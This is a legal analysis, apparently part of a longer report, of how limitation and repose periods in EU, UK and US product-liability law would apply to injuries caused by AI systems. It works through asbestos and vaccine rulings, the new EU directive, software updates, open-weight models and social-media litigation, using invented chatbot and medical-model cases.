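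Hans Moor worked as a mechanic and was exposed to asbestos from 1965 to 1978, according to MLL News' *A recent decision of the European Court of Human Rights*. Switzerland banned sprayed asbestos in 1975 and asbestos generally in 1989. Doctors diagnosed Moor with mesothelioma in 2004. The Council of Europe's *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* (2014) recounts that he sued his former employer shortly before he died in 2005, aged 58, and that his wife and children continued the case. The Swiss courts counted the ten-year limit from his last exposure in 1978, so his time to sue had run out in 1988, sixteen years before his diagnosis.

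In 2014 the Strasbourg court found that Switzerland had violated the family's right to a court. Asbestos diseases can take decades to develop, so a ten-year limit counted from exposure will leave many victims no chance to sue. The court objected to applying a fixed limit to people who, on the scientific evidence, could not have known they were ill, but it did not reject fixed limits in general.

Switzerland then lengthened its limit for personal injury to 20 years, effective 2020. That would not have saved Moor's claim, because 20 years from his last exposure ended in 1998. Even a 25-year limit would have ended in 2003, a year before the diagnosis. The EU's 25-year limit would have ended earlier still, because it runs from the product's release, which may come long before a worker's last contact with it.

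The second case was already in progress when the law changed. In the 1960s and 70s, Marcel Jann lived in a house he rented from Eternit, which processed asbestos at a nearby plant. He died of pleural cancer in 2006. In 2009, his widow and son began a civil claim against defendants including Eternit and two sons of its former owner, according to The Swiss Times' *Asbestos victims* (2024). The Swiss Federal Court suspended the proceedings for over four and a half years and eventually ruled that the claim was too late.

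In *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights again ruled against Switzerland, in a unanimous decision. It concluded that counting the ten years from the end of the exposure had impaired "the very essence" of the family's right to a court, and saw no reason to depart from the ruling in Moor's case. It also found that the proceedings had taken too long. The family received 20,800 Swiss francs. According to Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling*, the Federal Court later granted their request to reopen the case, and the high court in the canton of Glarus has to examine it again.

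These rulings would help the patient in Case B more than the woman in Case A, because scientists have established that radiation causes late cancers but not that childhood chatbot use causes psychiatric illness in adults. Going to Strasbourg is also slow, because a claimant has to lose in the national courts first. A win in Strasbourg is against the state, so she may then have to return to the national courts, as Jann's family did, to pursue the developer.

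### When an illness is visible but still getting worse

The EU's highest court considered the 1985 limits in 2026, in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of limitation periods under the PLD* (2026), a French woman received a Sanofi vaccine in 2003 and developed gradually worsening symptoms from 2004. In 2008 doctors diagnosed a rare muscle disorder, which she attributed to aluminium compounds in the vaccine. Her claim faced difficulties over both causation and timing.

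A court in Rouen asked the EU judges whether the three-year period could start when a progressive illness stabilised, instead of when the claimant knew or should have known about it. It also asked whether the flat ten-year limit violated the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EU Law Analysis (2025) explained these questions before the ruling.

The judges answered no to both questions. The three-year period starts once the damage has definitively become apparent and can be linked to the product, even if the illness is still getting worse. People with progressive illnesses can therefore normally sue within ten years, so the outer limit does not deprive them of a remedy. The French claimant developed symptoms about a year after her vaccination and was diagnosed after five years, which left her roughly five more to sue.

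The court distinguished her from people with latent injuries, who may have no way of knowing about the harm for many years. It said the Strasbourg approach to latent disease did not apply to her. This distinction matters for AI systems released before 9 December 2026. A patient whose cancer appears fifteen years after treatment could point out that the court's main reason for upholding the ten-year limit does not apply to him, because he had no illness to sue over within that time.

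The developer would answer that the court upheld the ten-year rule without an exception, and that the EU legislature chose to help people with latent injuries only if the product was new. The legislature's choice is a good but not conclusive argument, because the Charter ranks above a directive. Until a court decides such a case, it is safest to assume that the flat ten years apply.

### Which injuries qualify for 25 years?

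All four invented systems are released or installed in 2027, so the new directive governs Cases A, B and D. The table shows the outer limits, assuming they run from the release or installation date and nobody substantially modifies the system.

| Case | Clock starts | Ten years end | Injury appears | 25 years end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: psychiatric illness | January 2027 | January 2037 | 2040 | January 2052 |
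| B: second cancer | March 2027 | March 2037 | 2043 | March 2052 |
| D: injury from faulty code | January 2027 | January 2037 | 2039 | Exception probably does not apply |

In Case B, the overdose in 2028 causes a tumour that nobody can detect until 2043, so the patient could not have sued over it by March 2037. If he had reason to know in 2043 that the planning model was at fault and who made it, he has until 2046 to sue. If he could not have discovered this until 2051, he would have only until March 2052, the outer limit.

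An earlier injury could complicate his claim. Suppose the overdose also burned his skin in 2028, and he soon learned why. Under the *Sanofi* ruling, the three years could start before he knew the full extent of the damage. The developer could argue that the cancer was just a later consequence of the same overdose, so his time to sue ended in about 2031. He would reply that *Sanofi* concerned one illness that got worse, not two separate injuries. The *Wilson* asbestos case supports that distinction, but it is an American ruling and does not bind European courts.

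In Case A, the directive's wording helps the woman with a problem she would face in many American states. It defines personal injury to include "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The 25-year exception uses the same term, so it should cover a psychiatric illness. She does not have to show that a conversation is a "substance" or that using an app is "exposure". Her condition must be medically recognised, however, so loneliness or a strong attachment to a chatbot would probably not be enough.

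She also has to show that her injury was latent. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the final law, says the longer period is for injuries whose symptoms are slow to emerge "according to medical evidence". If she was well until 2040, the timing seems to fit. The developer might argue that her injury was not latent because it did not exist before then, but that argument would go too far, because it would also exclude many cancers in which the tumour forms only years after the exposure.

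Her early medical history could be a greater obstacle. If she became anxious at 15 and the anxiety slowly developed into severe depression, the developer would compare her to the claimant in *Sanofi*, whose illness was visible for years and merely got worse. On that view, she could have sued by January 2037 and so would not qualify for the exception. Her lawyers would answer that ordinary teenage anxiety gave no sign of the later illness. Expert witnesses would probably disagree on this too.

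The exception may not help someone whose symptoms are obvious but whose cause is unknown. For example, another girl might have used the same chatbot and been severely depressed by 2033, when she was 17, but nobody connected her illness with the chatbot until researchers established a link in 2040. Her three-year limitation period would not have started before 2040, because she could not have known that the product was defective. But her symptoms were not slow to emerge, so her right to compensation probably ended in January 2037. She would lose because she fell ill sooner than the woman in Case A, even though she had no more reason to sue before then.

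She could argue that an injury remains latent until someone can recognise it as an injury from the product. The word "latency" might cover this, but Parliament's summary refers to symptoms, which weakens her argument. She may have a better argument from *Sanofi*, where the court assumed that people can sue once they can link their damage to the product. She could not make that link within ten years.

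The wording is also awkward for people who fall ill near the end of the ten years. Suppose a second patient had the same treatment as the man in Case B but developed cancer in January 2037, with two months of the ordinary period left. It is unclear from the directive whether he would count as unable to sue in time "due to" latency. A strict court could say that he was able to sue, but if his cancer had appeared in April, he would clearly have qualified for the longer period. It would be strange for a later diagnosis to give him more time, so a court may prefer to ask whether he had a realistic opportunity to find a lawyer and prepare a claim.

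The worker in Case D has the weakest argument for the 25-year exception, because the defect that injured him was dormant but the injury itself was never latent. He could not have sued by January 2037, since he had not yet been hurt, but the directive requires the delay to come from the latency of an injury. The drafters did not extend the exception to hidden defects. His claim under the directive therefore expires two years before the accident, as it would in Tennessee.

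The worker might be able to rely on the Strasbourg rulings, but they don't clearly settle his case. Moor and Jann had already breathed in the dust when the ten years began, and there was a medical reason they could not know about the disease. But the worker was not exposed to any harm until the code failed. He could argue that this makes the rule even more unfair to him, while a developer could argue that he was not denied access to a court because he never acquired a right under the directive. Justice Kennedy described American repose periods in much the same way as the developer in *Waldburger*.

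### Losses that the directive leaves to national law

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, personal injury, some property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. An injured person can also recover resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. The directive does not cover financial losses that occur without any such injury or damage.

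The applicant in Case C has no claim under the directive, however quickly he discovers the error, because a refused loan is neither an injury nor damage to his property or data. He would need another basis for suing, such as a national rule against discrimination, a contract with the bank or EU data-protection law, all of which the directive leaves in place. The time limit would then depend on the country and the kind of claim, so an audit in 2034 might be soon enough in some countries and too late in others.

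The 25-year exception applies only to personal injury, including harm to mental health, and not to other losses covered by the directive. If a faulty program released in 2027 silently corrupts a family's digital photographs in 2028 and they find the damage in 2040, their claim is too late, even though they had no way of knowing about the loss earlier. The directive does not cover property used only for work at all, so if the failed code in Case D had wrecked the factory's machines without hurting anyone, the factory would have no claim under it.

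The worker may still have a claim under national law if he can prove that somebody was at fault. In *Sanofi*, the EU judges confirmed that injured people can bring such claims alongside or instead of a claim under the directive. Mason Hayes & Curran give as examples of fault a producer that fails to exercise appropriate vigilance and one that keeps selling a product despite known safety risks. If the developer in Case D knew by 2035 that its code was dangerous and warned nobody, the worker could rely on that failure even though his strict liability claim had expired. But a member state may not offer a second no-fault claim on the same basis as the directive.

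For this reason, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran tells producers that the ten-year limit will usually not be a complete defence to a claim in Ireland. The limit bars the claim that is easiest to prove, but the claimant can still sue by showing what the producer did wrong.

### The present law in Britain

The United Kingdom left the EU before the new directive and does not have to adopt it. Its legislation is still based on the 1985 rules. The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* created strict liability for defective products, and section 11A of the Limitation Act 1980 sets the time limits in England and Wales. In addition to the three-year limitation period, section 11A(3) imposes a ten-year long-stop, which runs from when the producer supplied the product and has no exception for latent injury.

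Under that long-stop, a British patient treated with the model in Case B would lose his strict liability claim in March 2037, as would a German or French patient if the product dated from before December 2026. The British patient might never have had such a claim, because the 1987 Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and software supplied over the internet may be neither. The model could still count as a product if it came as part of a physical treatment machine, because the Act covers a product contained in another product.

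A negligence claim for personal injury has no long-stop in English law. The woman in Case A could sue in negligence in 2040, and the worker in Case D in 2039, if they could prove that the developer had been careless. Britain therefore gives late claimants more time for the claim that is harder to prove, much as Tennessee might if its courts classed a chatbot as a service.

The Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, once reviewed time limits as a whole. According to Mondaq's *Stretching time limits*, it recommended a ten-year long-stop for claims other than personal injury, which it excluded to avoid injustice to people with asbestos diseases or trauma that emerges after the event.

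### The Law Commission's 25-year proposal

The Law Commission is now reviewing product liability. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the ten-year long-stop should be longer for latent harm and whether it causes difficulty for products that change repeatedly, such as some software. In a consultation that opened on 8 October 2026, the Commission provisionally supported a longer period for latent harm. Its *Product liability* proposes 25 years for such harm and a new long-stop period after a producer substantially modifies a product.

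These proposals would also bring many more AI systems under strict liability. The Commission would define products to include software and AI systems, whether built into a device or downloaded, as well as the design of social media and other online platforms. It would also create a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm. All of these changes would help the woman in Case A. At present, a British court might decide that her chatbot was not a product, which would leave her without a strict liability claim regardless of the ten-year long-stop. Under the proposals, she could have a strict liability claim until January 2052, if the reform covered a chatbot released in 2027.

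The Commission's summary uses the term "latent harm", which appears wider than the EU's "latency of a personal injury". If the final wording kept the wider term, the 25-year limit might apply to the family with the corrupted photographs, because the Commission also wants to compensate people for lost data. The worker in Case D would probably gain nothing, since his injury is not latent.

Lawyers who represent injured people have argued for this change. In Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), Fletchers Solicitors, a claimant firm, writes that strict liability claims regularly expire before people discover their injury or connect it with the product. It adds that the long-stop can prevent group claims from starting, because many potential claimants are already too late when they first speak to a lawyer. Firms like Fletchers would gain from more claims, but the second point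 is plausible for an AI system. If one planning model set the wrong dose for hundreds of patients, their cancers would appear over many years, and the first few might not reveal a pattern before the ten years ended.

Producers value a date after which they can stop worrying about old products. Mason Hayes & Curran warn that the EU's longer period could undermine that certainty. The British consultation is open until 14 January 2027, so the Commission may still change its mind about the figure or the exception.

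Even if the Commission keeps its proposal, the change may come too late for the invented cases. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. The EU left products already on the market under the old rules. If Parliament did the same, the systems in Cases A, B and D would stay under the flat ten-year long-stop, because all of them came out by March 2027. A patient in Lyon and a patient in Leeds could then receive the same overdose from the same model in 2028 and both fall ill in 2043. The Lyon patient could bring a strict liability claim, with an outer limit of March 2052, but the Leeds patient would have to prove negligence.

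## Whether a software update restarts the clock

The calculations so far have counted from a single day, such as the release of a chatbot in January 2027. That works for a drill, because a drill that injures someone in 2039 is much the same as when it left the factory. Software rarely stays the same that long. Developers patch it to fix bugs, retrain models on new data, and sometimes replace a model while keeping its name. Customers may also fine-tune a model by training it a little further on their own examples. If the developer runs the system on its own servers, an update replaces the old version for every user on the same day.

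The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that AI products exhibit "behavior", while traditional products have static conditions (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). Behaviour can change years after the sale, so a court has to decide which version injured the claimant and whether that version has its own repose period.

### Substantial modification in EU law

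Under Article 17(1)(b) of the European Union directive, a substantially modified product gets a new ten-year period, which starts when someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. According to Recital 58 in the directive's preamble, such a product is essentially a new one, and lesser updates do not affect the original period.

Under Article 4(18), a change is a substantial modification if product-safety rules treat it as substantial. If those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk.

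Most monthly patches would fail this test. A patch that only makes a model safer should also fail, however much it changes the model's answers, because it adds no risk. If the developer in Case B retrained its radiotherapy model to plan treatment for children as well as adults, the update would probably pass, unless the developer had foreseen the change in 2027.

The word "foreseen" gives developers some influence over the time limit. The EU's AI Act, which sets safety rules for AI systems, similarly says that a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the initial safety assessment. A developer that planned in 2027 to retrain its model every three years could therefore argue that the retraining in 2030 did not restart the time limit. A vague plan should not be enough, since nobody can assess the risks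 of an unspecified change, but no court has decided how detailed the plan must be.

Continuous learning also makes it hard to date the start of a new period. DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that a substantial modification can come from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning. According to recital 40, the new period starts when the modification is made. That date is clear if a developer retrains a model and releases it on a known day. But a model that adjusts itself slightly after every patient may change a great deal over five years without any one adjustment being substantial. The definition refers to the product's "original" performance, so a claimant could ask the court to compare the latest model with the first one, but the court would still have to choose the day on which the model had changed enough.

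### A new period and a later defect

The directive also has rules on defects that arise after release, but these rules do not themselves restart the clock. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer normally escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control includes being able to supply updates. Recital 50 applies the same principle to machine-learning algorithms.

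These provisions do not extend the ten-year period. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January 2027, and in January 2036 a small patch causes it to give dangerous advice about medicines. A user who follows the advice that month has a claim, and the developer cannot defend itself by saying that the defect appeared nine years after release. But she must sue by January 2037. Someone harmed by the same patch in February 2037 has no claim under the directive, even though the defect is only thirteen months old. If the patch had been a substantial modification, both could have relied on a new period ending in January 2046.

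The second user might also argue that the defective product was the patch itself, first supplied in 2036, because the directive treats software as a product. On that view, the patch's ten-year period has barely begun. The developer would cite recital 58, but the recital covers only the period "that applies to the original product" and does not rule out a separate period for the update. Her argument is reasonable, but if courts accepted it, the threshold for substantial modification would matter much less.

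A restart does not help people whom an earlier version has already harmed. The girl in Case A used her chatbot in 2027, and a complete overhaul in 2030 would not change her outer limit because the overhauled product did not make her ill. Nor would a later overhaul help the patient in Case B, who received the overdose in 2028. The worker in Case D could benefit, since the code was still running when it injured him. If the developer had substantially modified it in June 2031, the worker's right to compensation would last until June 2041. A restart can therefore preserve a claim over a dormant defect, which the 25-year exception probably does not cover.

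### The British proposal

The Law Commission has provisionally proposed a similar reset for Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act has no such rule. Strict liability can end while the developer is still rewriting the product if the ten years run only from the first supply, but the long-stop may never end if every update counts as a new supply. A reset limited to substantial modifications avoids both problems. The Commission says the whole reform should give consumers a straightforward route to compensation and businesses enough legal certainty to manage their risks.

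The proposal covers modifications "by a producer". That clearly includes a developer that retrains its own model, but it is less clear whether a hospital that fine-tunes one becomes a producer for this purpose. The Commission separately proposes to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply, so the hospital's status may depend on how the two proposals interact.

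The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's terms of reference include whether updates should affect the state-of-the-art defence, under which a producer escapes liability if science could not have revealed the defect. The EU directive already takes account of what science could have revealed while the product was under the manufacturer's control. As with later defects, the defence affects whether the claimant wins but doesn't change how long she has to sue.

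### Old aircraft and new parts

American law has no general rule on software updates, but it has a rule on new aircraft parts. The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* generally bars lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small civilian aircraft over an accident that happens more than 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery. If the claimant alleges that a new part, whether a replacement or an addition, caused the accident, a separate 18-year period runs for that part.

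If an aircraft delivered in 1980 received a new fuel pump in 1995 and crashed in 2005 because the pump failed, the pump's manufacturer could still be sued, because the pump's 18-year period runs until 2013. If an original part of the wing failed instead, the claim would be barred, because the aircraft's own period ended in 1998 and the new pump did not restart it for the wing. AVweb's *GARA* adds that a part's period starts when a mechanic installs it, so time in storage does not count.

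AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, defended this arrangement to its members by saying that a 28-year-old aircraft does not really exist. The airframe may be that old, but owners regularly replace the parts attached to it. Some software is similar. A factory's control program, for example, may consist of separate modules, and engineers can usually establish who replaced which module and when.

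A rule about replaced parts is harder to apply to a neural network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns during training, and retraining may change billions of them at once. No single weight is a separate part in the way a fuel pump is. A developer could say that retraining replaced every part, or that it replaced none because the model still has the same structure. Either description could be reasonable, and the claim might depend on which one the court accepted.

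### When a revised manual counts as a part

Courts have applied the aircraft rule to something other than hardware. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter* (2000), the claimants alleged that a helicopter crashed because its flight manual did not warn that the last two gallons of fuel were unusable. The helicopter was more than 18 years old, but the manufacturer had since revised the manual. A federal appeals court held that the manual was part of the aircraft because federal rules required the manufacturer to provide one.

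But not every revision restarted the 18 years. The claimants had to show that, within the period, the manufacturer had changed or removed something in the manual about the fuel system, and that this had caused the crash. The court said a revision on another subject would not be enough, just as a new rotor blade would not restart the period for a claim about faulty fuel tanks. A year later, in *Lyon v. Agusta*, the same court held that a manufacturer's failure to warn of a newly discovered problem does not restart the period either, since otherwise almost any old defect could become a new failure to warn.

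A California appeal court took a narrower view in *Rogers v. Bell Helicopter Textron* (2010), holding that a maintenance manual is not a part. Pilots need the flight manual to operate the aircraft, but mechanics use a maintenance manual on the ground, often for several models. The law firm Kreindler's web page *General Aviation Revitalization Act* describes the exception as covering new "instructions" issued after manufacture, which seems too generous to claimants given these decisions.

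AI systems also depend on written instructions. Many developers give a chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. If a developer deletes a line telling the model not to discuss drug doses and a user is hurt as a result, *Caldwell* is a good comparison, because the deleted line guided the system while it was operating. A guide on the developer's website for engineers who install the model seems more like a maintenance manual. The aircraft statute doesn't apply to either, but a court deciding the same question about software would have little else to rely on.

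### One model, three possible faults

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A developer releases a drug-dosing model in the EU in January 2027 and patches it every month. In June 2030 it retrains the model and supplies the new version to its customers. In September 2032 a hospital fine-tunes its copy on its own patients' records. In May 2039, after almost 150 patches, the model recommends ten times the correct dose for a patient, who suffers kidney failure within days.

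The patient's injury is not latent, so she cannot use the 25-year exception and needs an update to have restarted the clock. The table assumes that the monthly patches were too minor to restart it and that the hospital acted without the developer's consent. The last column applies a hypothetical ten-year version of the aircraft rule. All dates are outer limits, and the patient would also have to sue within the ordinary limitation period.

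| Source of the fault | EU rule, if both the retraining and the fine-tuning were substantial | EU rule, if neither was substantial | Restart for the changed part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, 2027 | Developer until June 2040; hospital until September 2042 unless it proves that its change did not affect the faulty part | Nobody since January 2037 | Nobody since January 2037 |
| Retraining, 2030 | Same as above | Nobody since January 2037 | Developer, since the accident falls within ten years of the retraining |
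| Hospital's fine-tuning, 2032 | Hospital until September 2042 | Nobody since January 2037 | Hospital, since the accident falls within ten years of its change |

If the fault was in the original weights, the two kinds of restart give opposite results. Under the aircraft rule, the 2030 retraining is irrelevant because it did not cause the accident. Article 17 restarts the period for the modified product as a whole, whether or not the modification caused the damage. The patient has the better argument, because the developer put the mistake on the market again in 2030 in what the law considers a new product. That answers the developer's objection that it should not be liable in 2039 for a mistake it made in 2027. She would have to sue within about thirteen months of her injury, before the developer's period ends.

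The hospital's own change might give her even more time against the developer. Article 17 refers to the modified product but does not specify who must have modified it. Read literally, it might extend the developer's liability for old faults to September 2042 because a customer changed the product. The developer would answer that the hospital is the manufacturer of the modified product, and that the period for the developer's own version ended in June 2040. That reading seems fairer, since a firm should not lose the protection of the outer time limit because of someone else's decision.

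If the retraining caused the fault, the developer's liability period depends on whether the change was substantial. If it was not, perhaps because the developer had described it in the 2027 risk assessment, the developer would still be responsible for the new defect, but only until January 2037. The patient's claim would then fail because the developer had planned the change in advance.

If the hospital caused the fault, Article 8(2) treats it as a manufacturer, provided that its change was substantial and outside the original manufacturer's control. A public hospital might argue that it never put the model into service "in the course of a commercial activity", as the definition requires. The directive leaves that point to the courts. If the hospital used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer probably authorised the modification, so the change is within the developer's control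 under Article 4(5). The patient would then sue the developer, and her outer limit would be September 2042.

The hospital also has a defence if it can show that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. It may be able to show this if it used a common fine-tuning method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The hospital could remove the new weights, enter the same patient's details and see whether the model still recommends the wrong dose. If the fine-tuning changed the original weights, the hospital would need a copy of the model from before September 2032 for this test.

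Even where the table lists "nobody", the patient could sue the hospital for ordinary negligence in most countries. She would have to prove that its staff should have noticed the dose.

### Restarting for the part or for the whole

The aircraft rule has the advantage of matching liability to what each firm did. A manufacturer that replaces a pump becomes newly liable for the pump but not for the rest of the aircraft. The rule would likewise let a software developer fix one module without reopening old disputes about the others. Its drawback is that claims over old defects expire while the product is still in use. In the example, the developer updated the model in 2030, re-released it and kept earning money from it, yet the injured patient would get nothing if the fault dated from 2027.

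A restart for the whole product protects that patient, but the outer limit can then have little effect. A developer that substantially modifies its model every three years would never reach the end of a ten-year period while the model remained on sale. The rule could also discourage improvements. In February 2037, the developer of an unmodified 2027 model has just become free of most strict liability claims. If it then substantially rewrites the model, it becomes liable again for ten years, possibly for the old faults too, so it may prefer to leave the model alone or withdraw it.

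The restart rule probably discourages safety patches less than developers might claim. Under the EU definition, a patch that only lowers the risk does not restart the clock. Article 11(2) also encourages patching during the first ten years, because a developer that fails to supply a necessary safety update cannot blame the defect on later events. The rule is a more serious concern when only extensive retraining can fix a deep flaw. Retraining can introduce new hazards, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against it once the ten years are over.

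For a neural network, restarting the period for the whole network seems the better rule. Retraining could have changed any of the model's behaviour, so the developer has to test all of it again and has a new chance to find old faults. The argument is weaker for conventional software in which an engineer can replace one module without changing the others. In those cases, a court could reach the aircraft result without any change to the directive by treating the patch as a product in its own right.

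### Open-weight models and their copies

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026) warned that such models raise concerns about "uncontrolled harms". The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old copies.

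Suppose a developer publishes a model in January 2027 and another firm posts an identical copy on its own website in 2036. The ten-year limit could run from the original release or from the date each copy is posted. Counting from each copy would expose the developer to claims for as long as anyone shared the file, so a court would probably count from the original release. Claims over the model would then expire in January 2037.

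If the second firm substantially modifies the model before releasing it commercially, the firm instead becomes a manufacturer with its own period, which would run until 2046. But if the modified model injures someone in 2039 because of a fault already in the 2027 weights, the second firm may avoid liability by proving that its modification did not affect the faulty part. The developer will argue that its own ten-year period ended in 2037. The injured person could then have no strict liability claim against either firm, although the product is legally only three years old.

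American courts have faced a similar problem with copied aircraft parts. In *Pridgen v. Parker Hannifin* (2007), Pennsylvania's highest court held that installing replacement engine parts did not restart the 18-year limit for the companies behind the original design, because another company had made the replacements. By that logic, a developer would not become liable again each time someone else built a new product from its model's weights.

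The developer's licence could complicate its defence. Under the directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and open-weight licences commonly permit users to modify the model. Read literally, this would make the developer responsible for changes by thousands of people it doesn't know. The preamble says that a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible. A written licence goes further than that, but giving everyone general permission to modify a model still seems very different from approving a particular change.

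The directive's exemption for non-commercial free and open-source software may cover some releases. The preamble, as the legal monitoring service Lexaris reproduces it, describes software with openly shared source code that users can freely use, modify and redistribute. A model with published weights but a restrictive licence may not meet that description. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services would also struggle to call the release non-commercial. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model at home and uploads the result for free could probably call that release non-commercial. If the hobbyist's change injures someone, the directive may offer no claim against the hobbyist, even on the day of the upload.

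## What pauses or shortens the time to sue

Most legal systems pause the limitation period for children, who cannot hire a lawyer or judge whether they have a claim. Courts may also pause it when a defendant hid the facts or while a class action is pending. These pauses seldom extend a repose period, so they are of limited help when an injury appears late. A contract can shorten the limitation period.

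### Childhood

Suppose the girl in Case A turned 11 on 1 June 2027, a few months after the chatbot's release. For most injury claims, California does not count the years before a person's eighteenth birthday. If a court decided that her claim arose when she used the chatbot, her two years would run from June 2034 to June 2036. In New York, she would have three years from her eighteenth birthday, until June 2037. Doctors diagnose her illness in 2040, so she would be too late in both states unless a discovery rule also gave her more time.

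Childhood tolling helps more when someone falls ill young. If the girl had become depressed at 15 and blamed the chatbot at once, tolling would have extended her deadline to sue under California's two-year limit from age 17 to age 20.

In product cases, Indiana does not pause the time to sue for children or people with a legal disability. Its statute applies "regardless of minority or legal disability" to both the two-year limitation period and the ten-year repose period. The Illinois federal court applied this law to the children in the Depakote litigation.

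In English law, the Limitation Act 1980 gives an injured child until her twenty-first birthday to sue, but section 28 provides that childhood does not extend the ten-year long-stop on strict liability claims. The girl's long-stop would end in January 2037, about five months before she turned 21. The table shows how these rules apply to Case A, assuming that the chatbot counts as a product.

| Claim | Deadline if time runs from her use in 2027 | Deadline if time runs from the 2040 diagnosis | Outer limit |
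|---|---|---|---|
| California | June 2036 | 2042 | None |
| Indiana, product claim | 2029 | Already too late | January 2037 |
| England, negligence | June 2037 | 2043 | None |
| England, strict liability | January 2037 | Already too late | January 2037 |

The new EU directive lets member states keep their own rules on pausing the three-year limitation period, but it does not provide for pausing the ten-year or 25-year expiry period.

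The pause generally covers only the child's own claim. Parents who want to recover medical bills, or who sue over a child's death, usually have to meet the ordinary adult deadline.

### Time limits in the social-media cases

The large body of litigation most similar to Case A concerns social media. In August 2026 an American appeals court let about 3,000 such lawsuits proceed (Novak Jones, 2026, *US court gives green light to 3,000 lawsuits*). Time limits have so far played a small part in the main rulings.

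A young woman named Kaley won the first big verdict in March 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that a California jury blamed Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube for her depression and anxiety. She had used social media compulsively as a small child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July.

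The Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) sent Kaley's case to trial after rejecting arguments about free speech, causation and the federal immunity for online publishers. Its order does not address time limits. Kaley was probably still a minor when the case began in 2023, which would explain why the companies did not raise the issue. Panish's *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025), a post by a law firm for the claimants, covers this case and two other test cases. The judge dismissed only one claim across the three cases, a failure-to-warn claim against YouTube, and the post does not mention a ruling on time limits.

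In Kaley's case, her mother testified that she learned of the dangers of social media only from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps. The judge considered this testimony in deciding whether an earlier warning might have helped. In a late claim under a discovery rule, the same testimony could excuse years of delay, but it would also suggest a date when the time limit began to run.

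The Breathitt County school district in rural Kentucky sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap in 2023 to make them pay for the disruption that compulsive use of their apps had caused in its schools. The companies argued that it had sued too late. Kentucky allows one year to sue for negligence and five for public nuisance, and the companies said the district's losses had begun in the 2015–16 school year. They pointed out that the district had installed a filter against social media by 2016, and that from 2017 the superintendent had spent about a fifth of his working time on social-media problems.

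In February 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the companies' argument that the school district had sued too late (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Under Kentucky's discovery rule, time starts when the claimant knows, or should know, that it has been wronged and by whom. The companies argued that Kentucky's highest court had limited the rule in 2010 to latent injuries, latent illnesses and professional malpractice, but the judge relied on a 2024 decision that described it more broadly. She also thought the companies had confused the content pupils saw with the design of the apps. The superintendent's struggles with content did not prove that he knew about weak age checks, poor parental controls or obstacles to deleting an account. The companies had the burden of proving that the district sued too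 late, and she found that they had not met it.

The ruling seems generous to the district. Someone who spends a day a week dealing with the effects of an app has good reason to ask whether its design is at fault, and in California suspicion alone would have started the limitation period. If other courts adopted the judge's distinction, the woman in Case A could complain at 19 that a chatbot had ruined her life and still argue that she knew nothing of its design defects. But no appeal court has reviewed the ruling, and the companies settled with Breathitt in May 2026, shortly before trial (Fortune, 2026). Childhood tolling also played no part in the case, because the plaintiff was a district rather than a child.

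In June 2026 the same judge left unresolved a second dispute about time limits, in a case where twenty-nine states had accused Meta of lying to the public about whether its apps were addictive. Meta said that some of its statements from 2018, 2020 and 2021 were too old under state limits of three to five years, which the two sides had paused through agreements signed in 2021 and 2023. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge declined to rule for Meta because it had not explained how the statements fell outside those limits. Meta also conceded that the limits barred only a few statements, and only in some states. It settled with state attorneys general in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

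No court has issued a comparable ruling in a suit over injuries from chatbots, and the families in *Garcia* and *Raine* sued early enough that the question did not arise. Character.AI had settled by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

### When the defendant hid the facts

Under the doctrine of fraudulent concealment, a defendant that hid a claim cannot count the time lost to the concealment toward the deadline. The details vary by state, but a claimant typically has to show that the defendant acted to conceal the facts, that she did not know them, and that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered them. She also has to describe the deception specifically.

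In the United States, a defendant's silence usually does not pause the time limit unless the defendant had a duty to speak. In *Zumpano v. Quinn* (2006), people who said that Catholic priests had abused them as children argued that their dioceses had covered up the abuse. New York's highest court dismissed their claims, holding that a wrongdoer is "not legally obliged to make a public confession" in order to benefit from a time limit, and that the claimants had always known who abused them. On that reasoning, a developer that privately tests its chatbot, finds a danger to children and files the report away does not pause the time limit.

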